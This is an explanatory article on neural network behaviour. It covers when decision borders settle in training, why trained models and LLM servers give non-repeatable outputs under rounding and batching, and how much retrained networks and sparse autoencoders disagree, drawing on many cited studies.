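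The link between fewer borders and robustness has some independent support. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, saw the same late fall in similar experiments. They also proved that a version of local complexity sets an upper limit on how much a ReLU network's output varies over the data. This makes robustness more plausible but doesn't guarantee it, because the limit applies to average variation, while an adversarial example exploits the worst direction at a single picture. Surviving one kind of attack doesn't guarantee robustness either, since another kind may find a harmful change that the first missed.

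Nobody has yet explained why the borders move so late. Humayun and colleagues say that it makes sense for a classifier to concentrate its borders where the class changes, but that this doesn't explain the delay.

### Do the activation patterns settle?

A network's answers on its training pictures can stay the same while its units keep switching on and off. Suppose that further training changes the constant in h2 from −1 to −1.3. For the input (1, 0.25), the sum for h2 falls from 0.25 to −0.05, so the unit turns off and the activation pattern changes from (on, on) to (on, off). The score rises from 0.75 to 1.25, and the class is still A.

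Local complexity roughly indicates when such changes are likely. When many borders lie close to a picture, a small update can move several of them past it and switch the corresponding units. Once those borders have moved away, the picture's pattern should be more stable, but the borders keep moving. In an MNIST network with enlarged starting weights, Humayun and colleagues saw the regions shift from one arrangement to another while robustness repeatedly rose and fell. Patterns can therefore keep changing well after the network fits the training labels, although the researchers didn't count how many units switched for individual pictures.

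How much the patterns change also depends on the kind of training. Patel and Montúfar distinguish "lazy" training, in which the linear regions stay much as they were at the start, from training in which the regions move substantially. A network trained lazily could fit its data with almost the same borders it began with, so its patterns would hardly change and there would be no late settling to observe.

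At the same time, the final layer of features can undergo neural collapse, in which the differences between training examples of the same class shrink towards zero. Papyan and colleagues described this in 2020. It goes further than Davel and colleagues' finding that deep layers have close to one activation pattern per class. Two dog images with the activations (4, 0) and (2, 0) already share a pattern, but they still differ in the first unit's activation. After a complete collapse, both might have the activations (3, 0).

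A network in that state represents every training picture of a dog the same way in its last layer, which makes the classes easy to separate but removes information about individual pictures. If the background varies within a class, for example, the last layer would no longer record which background a training picture had. That could make it harder to correct a shortcut by replacing only the final classifier. Hameed and colleagues found that networks sometimes discard useful attributes before the last layer, which is consistent with this but doesn't show that neural collapse is the cause.

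### Does the order come from the network or from the pictures?

A network can start by using averages only if they differ between classes. Suppose there are three inputs that are each 0 or 1, and the class depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even. In both classes, each input has a mean of 0.5 and each pair of inputs has a covariance of 0. Neither statistic distinguishes the classes, so the network has to learn the relation among all three inputs. Averages can help with photographs, because aeroplanes, for example, tend to have blue around them, which affects the average colour.

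The order also depends on how training works. In Refinetti and colleagues' single unit, means dominate the early updates because the output is still almost independent of the input. Belrose and colleagues give a related argument for deep networks. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, products of more pixels tend to be smaller. For independent pixels with a mean of 0.5, the average product is 0.25 for two and 0.125 for three. When the loss is written as a sum of terms containing such products, the terms with more pixels also have smaller coefficients. They offer this as an intuition rather than a proof, and it depends partly on how the inputs are scaled.

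I think both causes are needed. Natural images contain useful simple cues, and gradient descent tends to find them before the complicated ones. So "simplicity bias" is a poor name if it suggests that a network would learn simple rules from any data.

The early results are also more likely than the late ones to hold for larger networks. Belrose and colleagues found that network size had little effect on their image classifiers' learning curves, and they saw the early order in language models with up to 12 billion parameters. The clearest evidence for migrating borders comes from small networks without batch normalisation, some trained on only 1,000 digits for thousands of epochs. The ImageNet run with batch normalisation suggests that large image classifiers may never reach that stage in their usual training.

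### When to stop training

Stopping training as soon as the gap between training and test loss widens can be too early. The loss penalises confident errors heavily, so test loss can rise while test accuracy improves. Suppose a network classifies 80 of 100 test pictures correctly, giving the correct class a probability of 0.7 for those and 0.3 for the others. Its average loss is 0.53. After more training, it gets 85 right, but the probabilities are now 0.99 and 0.01. The average loss rises to 0.70, although the network makes fewer errors. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether anyone uses the probabilities. A doctor who reviews only uncertain cases would be worse off, because the remaining wrong answers would now look certain.

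Longer training can also make some networks more robust to tiny changes in a picture. Balestriero and colleagues suggest that adding local complexity to the loss might produce this robustness sooner, which would avoid much of the extra computation of training 37 times longer.

More training can make a network follow its data more closely, including the mistakes in it. There is little reason to expect extra training on the same pictures to remove a shortcut that works on all of them, because the loss is already close to zero. Mislabelled pictures, by contrast, keep producing large errors until the network memorises them, often with complex combinations that don't carry over to new pictures.

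The early epochs need separate attention. Achille and colleagues, cited by Refinetti and colleagues, found that later training couldn't reverse the effects of certain defects in the early training inputs, especially defects in their simple statistics. At the end of training, the validation set can help to choose a checkpoint, but it has to include the kinds of altered image the network should withstand, because clean photographs can't show when the network becomes robust to altered ones.

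## Does a trained network always give the same output for the same input?

In mathematics, it does. After training, the weights no longer change, and a network without a random step is a function, with exactly one output for each input. The small network from the first section gives (1, 0.25) a score of 0.75 every time, with both hidden units on. Internal decisions repeat along with the output, because each layer's values follow from those of earlier layers. (Training again produces new weights and therefore a different function.)

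People who ask a chatbot the same question twice often get two different answers. Either the software added a random step, the second input differed slightly from the first, or the computer rounded its numbers differently.

### Random steps

Language-model software usually draws each token at random from the softmax probabilities. A higher setting for what is called temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, while at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. Random draws can also produce the same text each time if the probabilities and the seed are the same, because the computer calculates its "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed.

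An image classifier needs no such draw, but someone can introduce randomness by mistake, for example by leaving dropout on after training. If dropout switches off h1 in the small network, the score for (1, 0.25) falls from 0.75 to 0 (ignoring dropout's usual rescaling), and the class changes from A to B. Leaving batch normalisation in training mode is a similar mistake, because a picture's output then depends on the other pictures in its batch.

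### Inputs that only look the same

In many chatbots, hidden text called the system prompt comes before the user's question and may include today's date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models with dates from throughout 2024 and kept everything else fixed. They checked that the multiple-choice questions didn't depend on the date. On these questions, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst dates averaged 2.5 percentage points and reached 6. On school mathematics problems, which the models solved step by step, the gap averaged 7.75 points and reached 14. No date was consistently better than the others.

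These gaps compare the two most extreme days of a year, so they are much larger than the typical day-to-day change. For one model on one benchmark, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also give the standard deviation of accuracy as a share of its mean, which was 0.78 per cent across dates, 0.61 per cent across batch sizes, 0.52 per cent across number formats and 0.48 per cent across types of graphics processor (GPU). By this measure, the date affected accuracy only somewhat more than the hardware and software settings did.

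The network is still a fixed function here, because a prompt with a new date is a new input. Evaluators can remove the date, or use the same date in every run and report it with their results.

### Rounding and the order of sums

Numerical differences can arise even when the input is exactly the same. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the rest away, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by Horace He and his colleagues at that AI company, gives this example, where 1e20 means 1 followed by 20 zeros:

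(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to affect the stored digits of 1e20, so it disappears. In the second line, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

The same problem occurs with less extreme numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1234, which rounds to 1230, and adding the second 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1238, which rounds to 1240.

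A unit's weighted sum may have thousands of terms. To save time, processors split the sum into pieces, add up the pieces in parallel and combine the results. How they split it depends on the hardware and software. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran convolutional networks on 75 platforms and found that the same network gave slightly different results for the same picture. On ordinary processors, the main cause was a difference in the use of SIMD instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. On GPUs, it was the choice of convolution routine. The software makes this choice while it runs, so on some platforms the results also varied from one run to the next.

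### When does a tiny difference change the class?

If rounding moves each logit by at most e, the top class's lead can shrink by at most 2e, so the class can change only if the two highest logits are within 2e of each other. In the small network, the input (1, 0.5) has a score of exactly 0 and is classified as B, but any upward error would make it an A. At (1, 0.25), the error would have to reach 0.75 to change the class.

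Schlögl and colleagues show both situations with real classifiers. For one picture, two Intel processors gave the class "shirt" a probability of 0.98742348 and an AMD processor gave it 0.98742346. For another, the Intel processors output "shirt" with a probability of 0.50000011, while the AMD processor output "coat" with 0.49999996. Few ordinary pictures come this close to a tie, but an attacker can construct one. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) designed inputs whose class depends on the mathematical library used. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of them work, gives the example of an image classified as "cat" with Intel's library and "dog" with Nvidia's.

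A tiny numerical error can change a network's internal decisions without changing the class. At (0.5, 0.5), the sums for h1 and h2 are both exactly zero, so both units are off. An error of a billionth could switch either unit on and change the activation pattern, but the score would hardly move from 0.5, because a ReLU unit outputs almost nothing when its sum is barely above zero. For inputs close to a switching line, the on/off states are therefore less repeatable than the class. An exact decision tree could send such an input down a different path on another computer, but the two leaves would give almost the same score.

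### Why language-model servers vary

Thinking Machines Lab points out that a language model typically generates text without using any GPU routine whose result depends on the order in which cores finish. Some routines do add up the results of thousands of parallel cores in whatever order they finish, and many people blame this for the variation at temperature 0. As a check, the researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got results that were identical down to the last digit.

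They identify changes in batch size as the main cause. A server processes several users' requests together, and how many depends on how busy it is. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums for different requests. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation. If the server received the same set of requests again, it would return the same outputs, but users can't control what others send.

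To measure the effect, the researchers gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, the model went on to write that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other eight.

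They then replaced the usual routines with batch-invariant ones, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence for their explanation because the variation disappeared when they changed the suspected cause, although they report the test for only one model and one prompt.

A model needs batch-invariant routines for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Attention is the hardest, because its sums include more entries as the text gets longer. To combine 1,000 entries, ordinary software might split them into four pieces of 250 to keep the cores busy, then use a different number of pieces when the server's load changes. The batch-invariant routine always uses pieces of a fixed size, such as 256, so it makes three full pieces and one of 232 under any load.

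Calculating with more digits also makes outputs more repeatable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that outputs varied substantially under greedy decoding in BF16, a common 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. With 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven, outputs were nearly perfectly repeatable. The paper's method, LayerCast, calculates in 32 bits but stores the weights in 16 to save memory. The order of addition still varies, but the extra digits make the rounding errors smaller, so fewer near-ties flip.

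### One token or a thousand

A classifier makes one final choice per picture, but a language model makes one for every token, and each choice becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose rounding has a 0.1 per cent chance of changing any one choice. The chance that a text of 1,000 tokens stays the same is then 0.999^1000, or 37 per cent. After the first change, the model is continuing a different text, so later tokens can differ even where there was no near-tie.

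Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how token probabilities vary between runs before the variation changes any text. They ran four language models on four types of GPU, 50 times per setting, with a test question alongside randomly chosen ones. They compared the probabilities only up to the first point where any of the 50 texts diverged, so every run had the same preceding text.

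The logits varied by similar amounts for likely and unlikely tokens, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were between about 0.1 and 0.9. This is because, under softmax, a small change in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p·(1 − p) times as much. If the logit rises by 0.02, a probability of 0.5 rises by 0.005, while a probability of 0.99 rises by only 0.0002. Many tokens, such as the second half of a word, have a probability close to 1, which therefore hardly changes at all.

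The four models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, showed similar variation, and so did smaller versions of one of them. Fu and colleagues conclude that models differ in repeatability mainly because some write longer answers or make more close choices. They suggest estimating a model's sensitivity from the probabilities in a single run, which would take much less computation than 50 runs. They haven't tested how well these estimates predict changes in the text.

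### The same average, different answers

A benchmark score can hide changes in individual answers. If three of 100 answers change from right to wrong and three others change from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same. *Dataset-Level Metrics Attenuate Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such changes in diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. One question asked what is likely where winds blow from the ocean to the shore, and the correct answer was heavier rainfall. The model chose frequent hurricanes when it ran with 8-bit numbers and cold temperatures when it ran with either of two 16-bit formats. Both answers were wrong, so its score didn't change.

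Strictly speaking, rounding the weights to 8 bits makes a slightly different network, so this example involves more than the order of addition. Fang and colleagues also report a "sample-level" spread of about 0.44 on one benchmark, compared with a spread of 0.0006 in overall accuracy. The larger figure describes differences between questions within a single setting, and any test with 73 per cent accuracy would give almost the same value. Their flip rate is more informative because it gives, for each question, the share of settings in which the answer differs from the most common one.

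Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 twice on each of seven dates, and each pair of runs had identical scores on all three benchmarks. They take this as strong evidence that the model was deterministic on a given date, but two runs can get the same scores while giving different answers.

### Pictures from the same seed

Image generators start from random numbers, so users often fix the seed and expect to get the same picture again. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) compared pictures that six generators made one at a time with pictures they made in a batch, keeping the prompt and seed fixed. Whenever they repeated a run exactly, with the same batch on the same GPU, every pixel matched. Nearly every picture changed when it was made in a batch instead of on its own.

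The table shows the average structural similarity between the two versions, where 1 means identical. The figures come from the largest test sets, with up to 100 prompts each. Diffusion models refine the whole picture in steps, while autoregressive models produce it token by token, like text.

| Generator | Type | 16-bit numbers (BF16) | 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDream-O1 | diffusion | 1.000 | 0.686 |
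| FLUX 3 Klein | diffusion | 0.999 | 0.893 |
| SDXL | diffusion | 0.876 | not given |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | diffusion | 0.875 | 0.863 |
| Emu3.5 | autoregressive | 0.598 | 0.597 |
| Janus-Pro-7B, greedy decoding | autoregressive | 0.418 | not given |

The 8-bit figures are for floating-point numbers, except for Emu3.5, which used integers. With 8-bit integers, HiDream-O1 again produced identical pictures.

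The low figures for the autoregressive models fit the explanation for text, in which one changed token alters everything after it. But there were only two such models, so other differences between the generators could also contribute. Most of the changed pictures were as good as the originals, but Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard correctly when it generated the image alone and with wrong or corrupted digits when it generated the image in a batch.

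Conde and colleagues traced the first difference in one Janus-Pro picture to a normalisation step in layer 11. When they fixed the calculations for normalisation, attention and the linear layers together, all 576 tokens matched again. In Qwen-Image's 8-bit version, the batch also affected the result more directly. The software rounded the whole batch's activations on one scale, so other requests could change how coarsely it rounded a given picture's values.

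Janus-Pro's output did not depend on the other prompts in the batch as long as the batch size and the padded length of the prompts stayed the same. Fu and colleagues found that outputs varied even at a fixed batch size, but the other questions in their batches changed from run to run and probably differed in length. A change in length can also alter how the software splits its sums.

### Deterministic modes and their cost

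vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, now offer modes based on batch-invariant routines. According to *Vosti* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 also builds such routines into its training software.

These modes don't yet remove every difference. A server may process a long prompt all at once or in chunks, and it may reuse stored results for an opening that several prompts share. *Vosti* tested variations in these choices and in batch size, and found mismatched logits in both vLLM's and SGLang's modes. A mismatch changes the text only if it reverses a close choice, but it shows that batch invariance alone doesn't make a whole system deterministic. *Vosti* also presents a system of the same name, designed to give identical logits in all these cases, and reports that its speed is comparable to existing software's when most of the work is generating text rather than reading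 prompts.

Making outputs repeatable usually slows the system down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, vLLM answered 1,000 requests in 26 seconds in its normal mode, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention routine. The researchers had made little effort to optimise either batch-invariant version. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a further slowdown on shared servers, where one request that needs determinism forces the whole batch through the slower routines. In its test, this cut the number of tokens per second by 56 per cent.

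LLM-42 instead generates text with the fast routines, checks it against a repeatable calculation and goes back to correct any token that fails. *CoRun* (2026) also keeps the fast routines, but pads each batch to a fixed size. When the batch size is fixed, many routines give a request the same result regardless of its position in the batch or the other requests in it.

The simplest way to get exact repeats of a picture is to generate pictures one at a time on the same GPU with the same software. This worked for all six generators, but it is slower and doesn't give exact repeats across different hardware. None of 100 Janus-Pro pictures was identical on two types of GPU.

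### Is determinism desirable?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic inference "kills" what makes language models useful. They reason that a model assigns probabilities to a range of possible answers, so giving only one answer per prompt hides its uncertainty. They report that testing a single answer overstates reliability and misses rare dangerous outputs, which appear only over many samples. Deterministic inference also rules out self-consistency, which samples several solutions to a problem and takes the most common result.

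These are good reasons to sample many answers instead of decoding greedily, but they aren't reasons to give up repeatable arithmetic. Determinism, as *Vosti* defines it, requires identical logits whenever the prompt and the state of the random-number generator are the same. A researcher can still use 100 seeds to get 100 different answers, take a vote among them or search them for dangerous ones, and later reproduce any of them exactly, which makes a rare harmful answer easier to investigate.

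Rounding noise is also a poor substitute for sampling. In the Feynman test, the two continuations must have had almost equal probabilities, or rounding could not have changed which one ranked higher. Sampling at temperature 1 would therefore have chosen them about equally often. The noise instead produced a split of 992 to 8, which reflects how the server batched its requests rather than the probabilities the model assigned.

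Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction between deliberate sampling and numerical noise. They accept that exact repeatability is extremely valuable for debugging and some scientific audits, but they don't think it should be the default aim. They would rather have stable probabilities, so that repeated sampling gives each kind of answer about as often one day as the next, and stable meaning, so that differently worded answers agree in substance.

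Exact arithmetic helps with the first of these aims, because identical logits give identical probabilities. It doesn't guarantee the second, since a deterministic model can still give a different answer when the date in its prompt changes. The stronger objection to making exact arithmetic the default is that it slows the server. Someone who wants a draft email gains little from being able to reproduce it exactly, but an auditor who has to establish why a system refused a loan may need to repeat the same calculation.

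## Does training again on the same data produce the same decisions?

A second training run on the same data usually produces a network that is about as accurate as the first but classifies some inputs differently. Churn is the share of inputs on which two trained networks output different classes.

Accuracy sets only a loose limit on churn. Suppose two networks each classify 90 of 100 pictures correctly. Churn is zero if they make the same ten mistakes, but they disagree on 20 pictures if each gets a different ten wrong. That is the maximum, because they give the same answer whenever both are right. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) proves that churn is at most the sum of the two networks' error rates.

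To measure how much churn occurs in practice, they also trained ten ResNets for each dataset, using the same data and settings but different random choices. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Churn | Churn where one network is right | Churn where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 5.7 | 2.6 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3 | 26.8 | 11.4 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 15.2 | 5.9 | 44.8 |

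On ImageNet, a second network trained on the same data misclassified about one in 17 of the pictures that the first got right. Retraining has a larger effect than rounding in a finished network, which changes the class only when the top two classes are nearly tied. Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the networks differed substantially in their full lists of probabilities as well as in their top classes.

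### Which random choices matter?

Training runs can differ in their starting weights, the order of the examples, data augmentation, and random steps such as dropout. Even with all of these fixed, rounding on a GPU can vary from run to run.

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, tested these sources separately by giving each its own seed and varying one seed at a time. They trained 100 networks per source. With a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, average churn was 10.7 per cent when only the starting weights varied, 10.6 for data order, 10.7 for augmentation and 10.5 for the GPU's arithmetic. Varying everything at once also gave 10.7 per cent, so the effects don't accumulate.

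To find the smallest change that would have the same effect, they changed the starting value of one weight in the first layer by one bit, the smallest step a 32-bit number allows, and kept everything else identical. In one pair of runs, accuracy differed by 0.18 percentage points after the first epoch, 2.33 after the second and 10.42 after the third. By the end of training, the accuracies were 90.0 and 90.1 per cent. But across 100 runs with different one-bit changes, churn averaged 10.6 per cent, about as much as with completely new starting weights.

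In a linear classifier, the one-bit change left every test prediction the same, because the loss has a single lowest point and both runs stay close together on the way to it. Adding one hidden layer was enough to make the runs diverge.

The small network from the first section shows one way a tiny difference can grow. At (0.5, 0.5), the sum for h1 is exactly zero, so the unit is off and this example doesn't change its weights. If the sum were a billionth higher, h1 would be on. The network gives A a probability of 0.62, so if the label is B and the learning rate is 0.1, one training step would then lower both weights into h1 by about 0.031. Real networks may also diverge in other ways, and Summers and Dinneen leave a theory of the instability to future work.

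In other experiments, some sources of randomness had more effect than others. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 using CPUs. Churn was 8.0 per cent with nothing fixed, 7.9 with data order and augmentation fixed, 5.7 with only the starting weights fixed, and zero with everything fixed. On GPUs, even with everything fixed, the weights began to differ within 100 steps and churn was 3.7 per cent. That is substantial, but less than half the churn from all sources together.

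The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) repeated the one-bit experiment and confirmed the result, but found that it depends on how long training lasts. In *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) note that earlier studies also disagree about whether starting weights or data order matters more.

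### When training is most sensitive

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, changed the weights at different times during training. Their procedure was:

1. Train a network up to a chosen step.
2. Copy it, and change the copy's weights slightly.
3. Finish training both copies with exactly the same examples, order and augmentation.
4. Compare the finished networks.

Their main measure was the loss barrier. They moved in a straight line from one network's weights to the other's and recorded how far the training loss rose above the level expected from the losses at the two ends. A high barrier means the runs ended in separate valleys of the loss.

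With a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier. The same changes had far less effect after 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the starting weights, produced a barrier.

A barrier doesn't prove that two networks compute different functions. If we swap h1 and h2 in the small network, along with their connections, the score stays the same for every input. But averaging the weights of the original and the swapped version gives

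s = 0.5 − ReLU(x1 − 0.5)

which puts (0.5, 1) in class A, although both versions put it in B. Kwok and colleagues therefore reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible. The barriers remained, and the networks' internal representations differed too. A better matching might still lower the barriers, but the researchers consider this unlikely because the same method does reduce barriers between networks with different starting weights.

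Summers and Dinneen appear to contradict this result, but their experiment was different. They kept runs identical for a number of epochs, then let the random choices differ. Even when runs were identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, the finished networks varied in accuracy almost as much as when the runs had differed from the start. Summers and Dinneen concluded that the beginning of training isn't especially sensitive. However, their random differences continued until the end of training, whereas Kwok and colleagues made a single change. A run can recover from one late disturbance and still drift under thousands of them. The studies also used different measures, and Kwok and colleagues note that networks with no barrier between them can still perform differently on individual examples.

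Wider, shallower networks, larger batches and a slower increase in the learning rate at the start all made training more stable but didn't remove the early sensitivity. Networks that start from pretrained weights are usually much more stable. But on two language tasks, BERT had larger barriers after longer pretraining.

### Why accuracy stays stable

Jordan trained a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, for 64 epochs each time, changing only the seed. Average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. To find out whether the best runs would also do better on other pictures, he split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so they had mostly been lucky with particular pictures.

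Accuracy can stay stable across runs that get different pictures wrong, because the differences largely cancel. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures from two classes. Every run classifies 9,000 correctly and independently has an even chance of getting each of the other 1,000 right. Accuracy averages 95 per cent, with a standard deviation of only about 0.16 percentage points, or 16 pictures. Yet any two runs disagree on about 500 pictures, a churn of 5 per cent.

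Jordan's networks behaved much like this. One picture was classified correctly in 36.2 per cent of runs and another in 60.7 per cent. If the errors were independent, both would be correct in 21.97 per cent of runs, and the actual figure was 21.83. For n pictures with independent errors, the variance of the accuracy is

(1/n²) · Σ e·(1 − e)

where e is the share of runs that get a given picture wrong. This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points for Jordan's networks, and he measured 0.149. The small remainder reflects real differences in quality. From it, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar pictures would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

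Jordan also showed that this variation follows from a known property of retrained networks. Of the pictures that 70 per cent of the networks call a cat, about 70 per cent are cats. For two classes, this property implies that the standard deviation of test accuracy is about √(error rate / 2n), where n is the number of test pictures, as long as the networks differ little in real quality. With an error rate of 5 per cent and 10,000 pictures, that is again 0.16 points. The formula closely matched the results on 511 two-class tasks, which Jordan made by dividing the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in different ways.

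Choosing the seed with the best test score is therefore almost useless for a standard image classifier trained to completion, but it can help in other cases. When networks were trained for four epochs instead of 64, the real differences between them had a standard deviation of 0.52 points. When Jordan fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, the standard deviation was 2.08 points for the larger version and 0.21 for the smaller one. For networks trained on ImageNet, it was 0.03 points on photographs and 0.26 on drawings of the same objects. Similar average accuracy on familiar data is therefore weak evidence that networks will perform similarly under new conditions.

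Banerjee and colleagues object that accuracy and churn depend only on the final class. For tasks with two classes, they collect the gap between the two logits for every test input and compare one network's distribution of gaps with the average distribution over many runs. They measure what share of the inputs they would have to discount to make the two distributions match. This can reveal differences in confidence when the classes agree, but it can miss churn. If one network has gaps of 2 and −2 on two pictures and another has −2 and 2, their distributions are identical even though the networks disagree on both pictures.

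### Do the same internal decisions return?

Some internal patterns recur in retrained networks. Baldock and colleagues found this for the layer at which a picture's predicted class stops changing, and Li and Zhang found it for many large interactions. Both measures describe what a network distinguishes, but they don't identify the units or connections that make the distinctions.

Summers and Dinneen used centred kernel alignment to compare how networks represent the same pictures at several layers. At most layers, networks that shared their starting weights and differed only in data order or GPU arithmetic were about as similar to each other as networks with different starting weights. So networks trained from the same starting weights can still form different internal representations.

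It is harder to tell whether individual features recur, because the tools for finding features also give different results from run to run. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this variation separately in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the same layer of one trained language model, Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the autoencoders' starting weights differed.

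Each autoencoder had about 33,000 features. An algorithm paired every feature in one with a feature in the other so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner whether the pairing used the weights that detect it or the weights that write it back into the layer, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles.) Only 42 per cent of the features were shared, and 30 per cent were shared for larger autoencoders on Llama 3 8B.

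The language model was the same each time, so none of this variation comes from retraining it. Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One appeared to respond to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and this description predicted well where the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder was almost unrelated. Even when nine autoencoders were compared, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

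Agreement between runs also depends on the type of autoencoder. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training was robust to a change of seed, but it tested only two seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies with high agreement used smaller autoencoders and a different design, with ReLU and a penalty on total activity. Their own tests also found more overlap with that design. Agreement rose with longer training and fell as the number of features grew.

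*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) explains why unstable features may still reflect something real in the network. Suppose a layer's activity varies along three dimensions. One autoencoder might describe it with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another with (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). No direction in the first set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the second, so by Paulo and Belrose's rule they share no features. But both sets span the same space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions, and that removing a single unstable feature had little effect.

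Studies of retrained networks therefore need a baseline for how much a method's results vary on one network. If autoencoders on two retrained networks shared 30 per cent of their features, the networks might still represent the same things, because two autoencoders on one network can share just as few. Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits also varied on a fixed network, depending on the choice of pictures. A fair test would repeat the method several times on each network and check whether results differ more between networks than within one.

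More repetitions can't always identify one correct explanation, because two different circuits can pass the same test, as they did in the small network. Choosing between them requires further criteria, such as whether each circuit works for more inputs.

### Making the answers more repeatable

The most direct way to make training repeatable is to fix every random seed and use deterministic arithmetic. Bhojanapalli and colleagues did this on CPUs and got identical weights and zero churn. Summers and Dinneen found that deterministic routines made operations about 15 per cent slower in the GPU library they tested. These measures let an auditor repeat a training run exactly, but the decisions are just as arbitrary, because another seed would have changed some of them and a small correction to the data might have too.

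Averaging the predictions of several networks makes the answers themselves more stable. In Summers and Dinneen's tests, churn fell from 10.7 per cent for single networks to 6.9 for pairs, 4.1 for groups of five and 2.0 for groups of 20. The computation needed for training rises in proportion to the number of networks. A method that needs less computation averages five snapshots from a single training run, raising and lowering the learning rate in cycles so that the snapshots differ. This reduced churn to 6.1 per cent. Also averaging predictions over mirrored and cropped copies of each test picture reduced it to 4.6 per cent, with no extra training but more computation for each prediction.

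Distillation trains one network to imitate the group, so only one network has to run for each prediction. Bhojanapalli and colleagues propose a variant called co-distillation, which trains two networks together, penalises differences between their probabilities, and keeps only one of the networks. This doubles the computation needed for training. They also add a term that rewards confident predictions, because a change in the probabilities is less likely to change the predicted class when its probability is far above the others. The table shows the churn, in per cent, between the single networks from independent repetitions.

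| Method | Training cost | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 5.7 | 26.8 | 15.2 |
| Rewarding confidence only | 1× | 5.6 | 26.6 | 14.9 |
| Distilling two networks into one | 3× | 4.5 | 18.9 | 12.9 |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 4.3 | 17.7 | 11.5 |
| Co-distillation and rewarding confidence | 2× | 4.2 | 17.1 | 11.1 |

Most of the improvement came from co-distillation, which also raised accuracy on all three datasets. Rewarding confidence on its own did little, and on ImageNet it made the network's probabilities less reliable estimates of how often it is right.

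### When the training sample changes

People often retrain a network because they have new data. Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied this case with small networks that predict properties of molecules and materials, such as whether a compound is toxic. From each training set they drew ten new samples of the same size, with replacement, so some examples appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. They trained a network on each sample and compared all 45 pairs of networks.

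Across nine datasets, two networks differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average but disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8 per cent of the test items. A chemist who uses such predictions to decide which molecules to make could get a noticeably different list after retraining the network.

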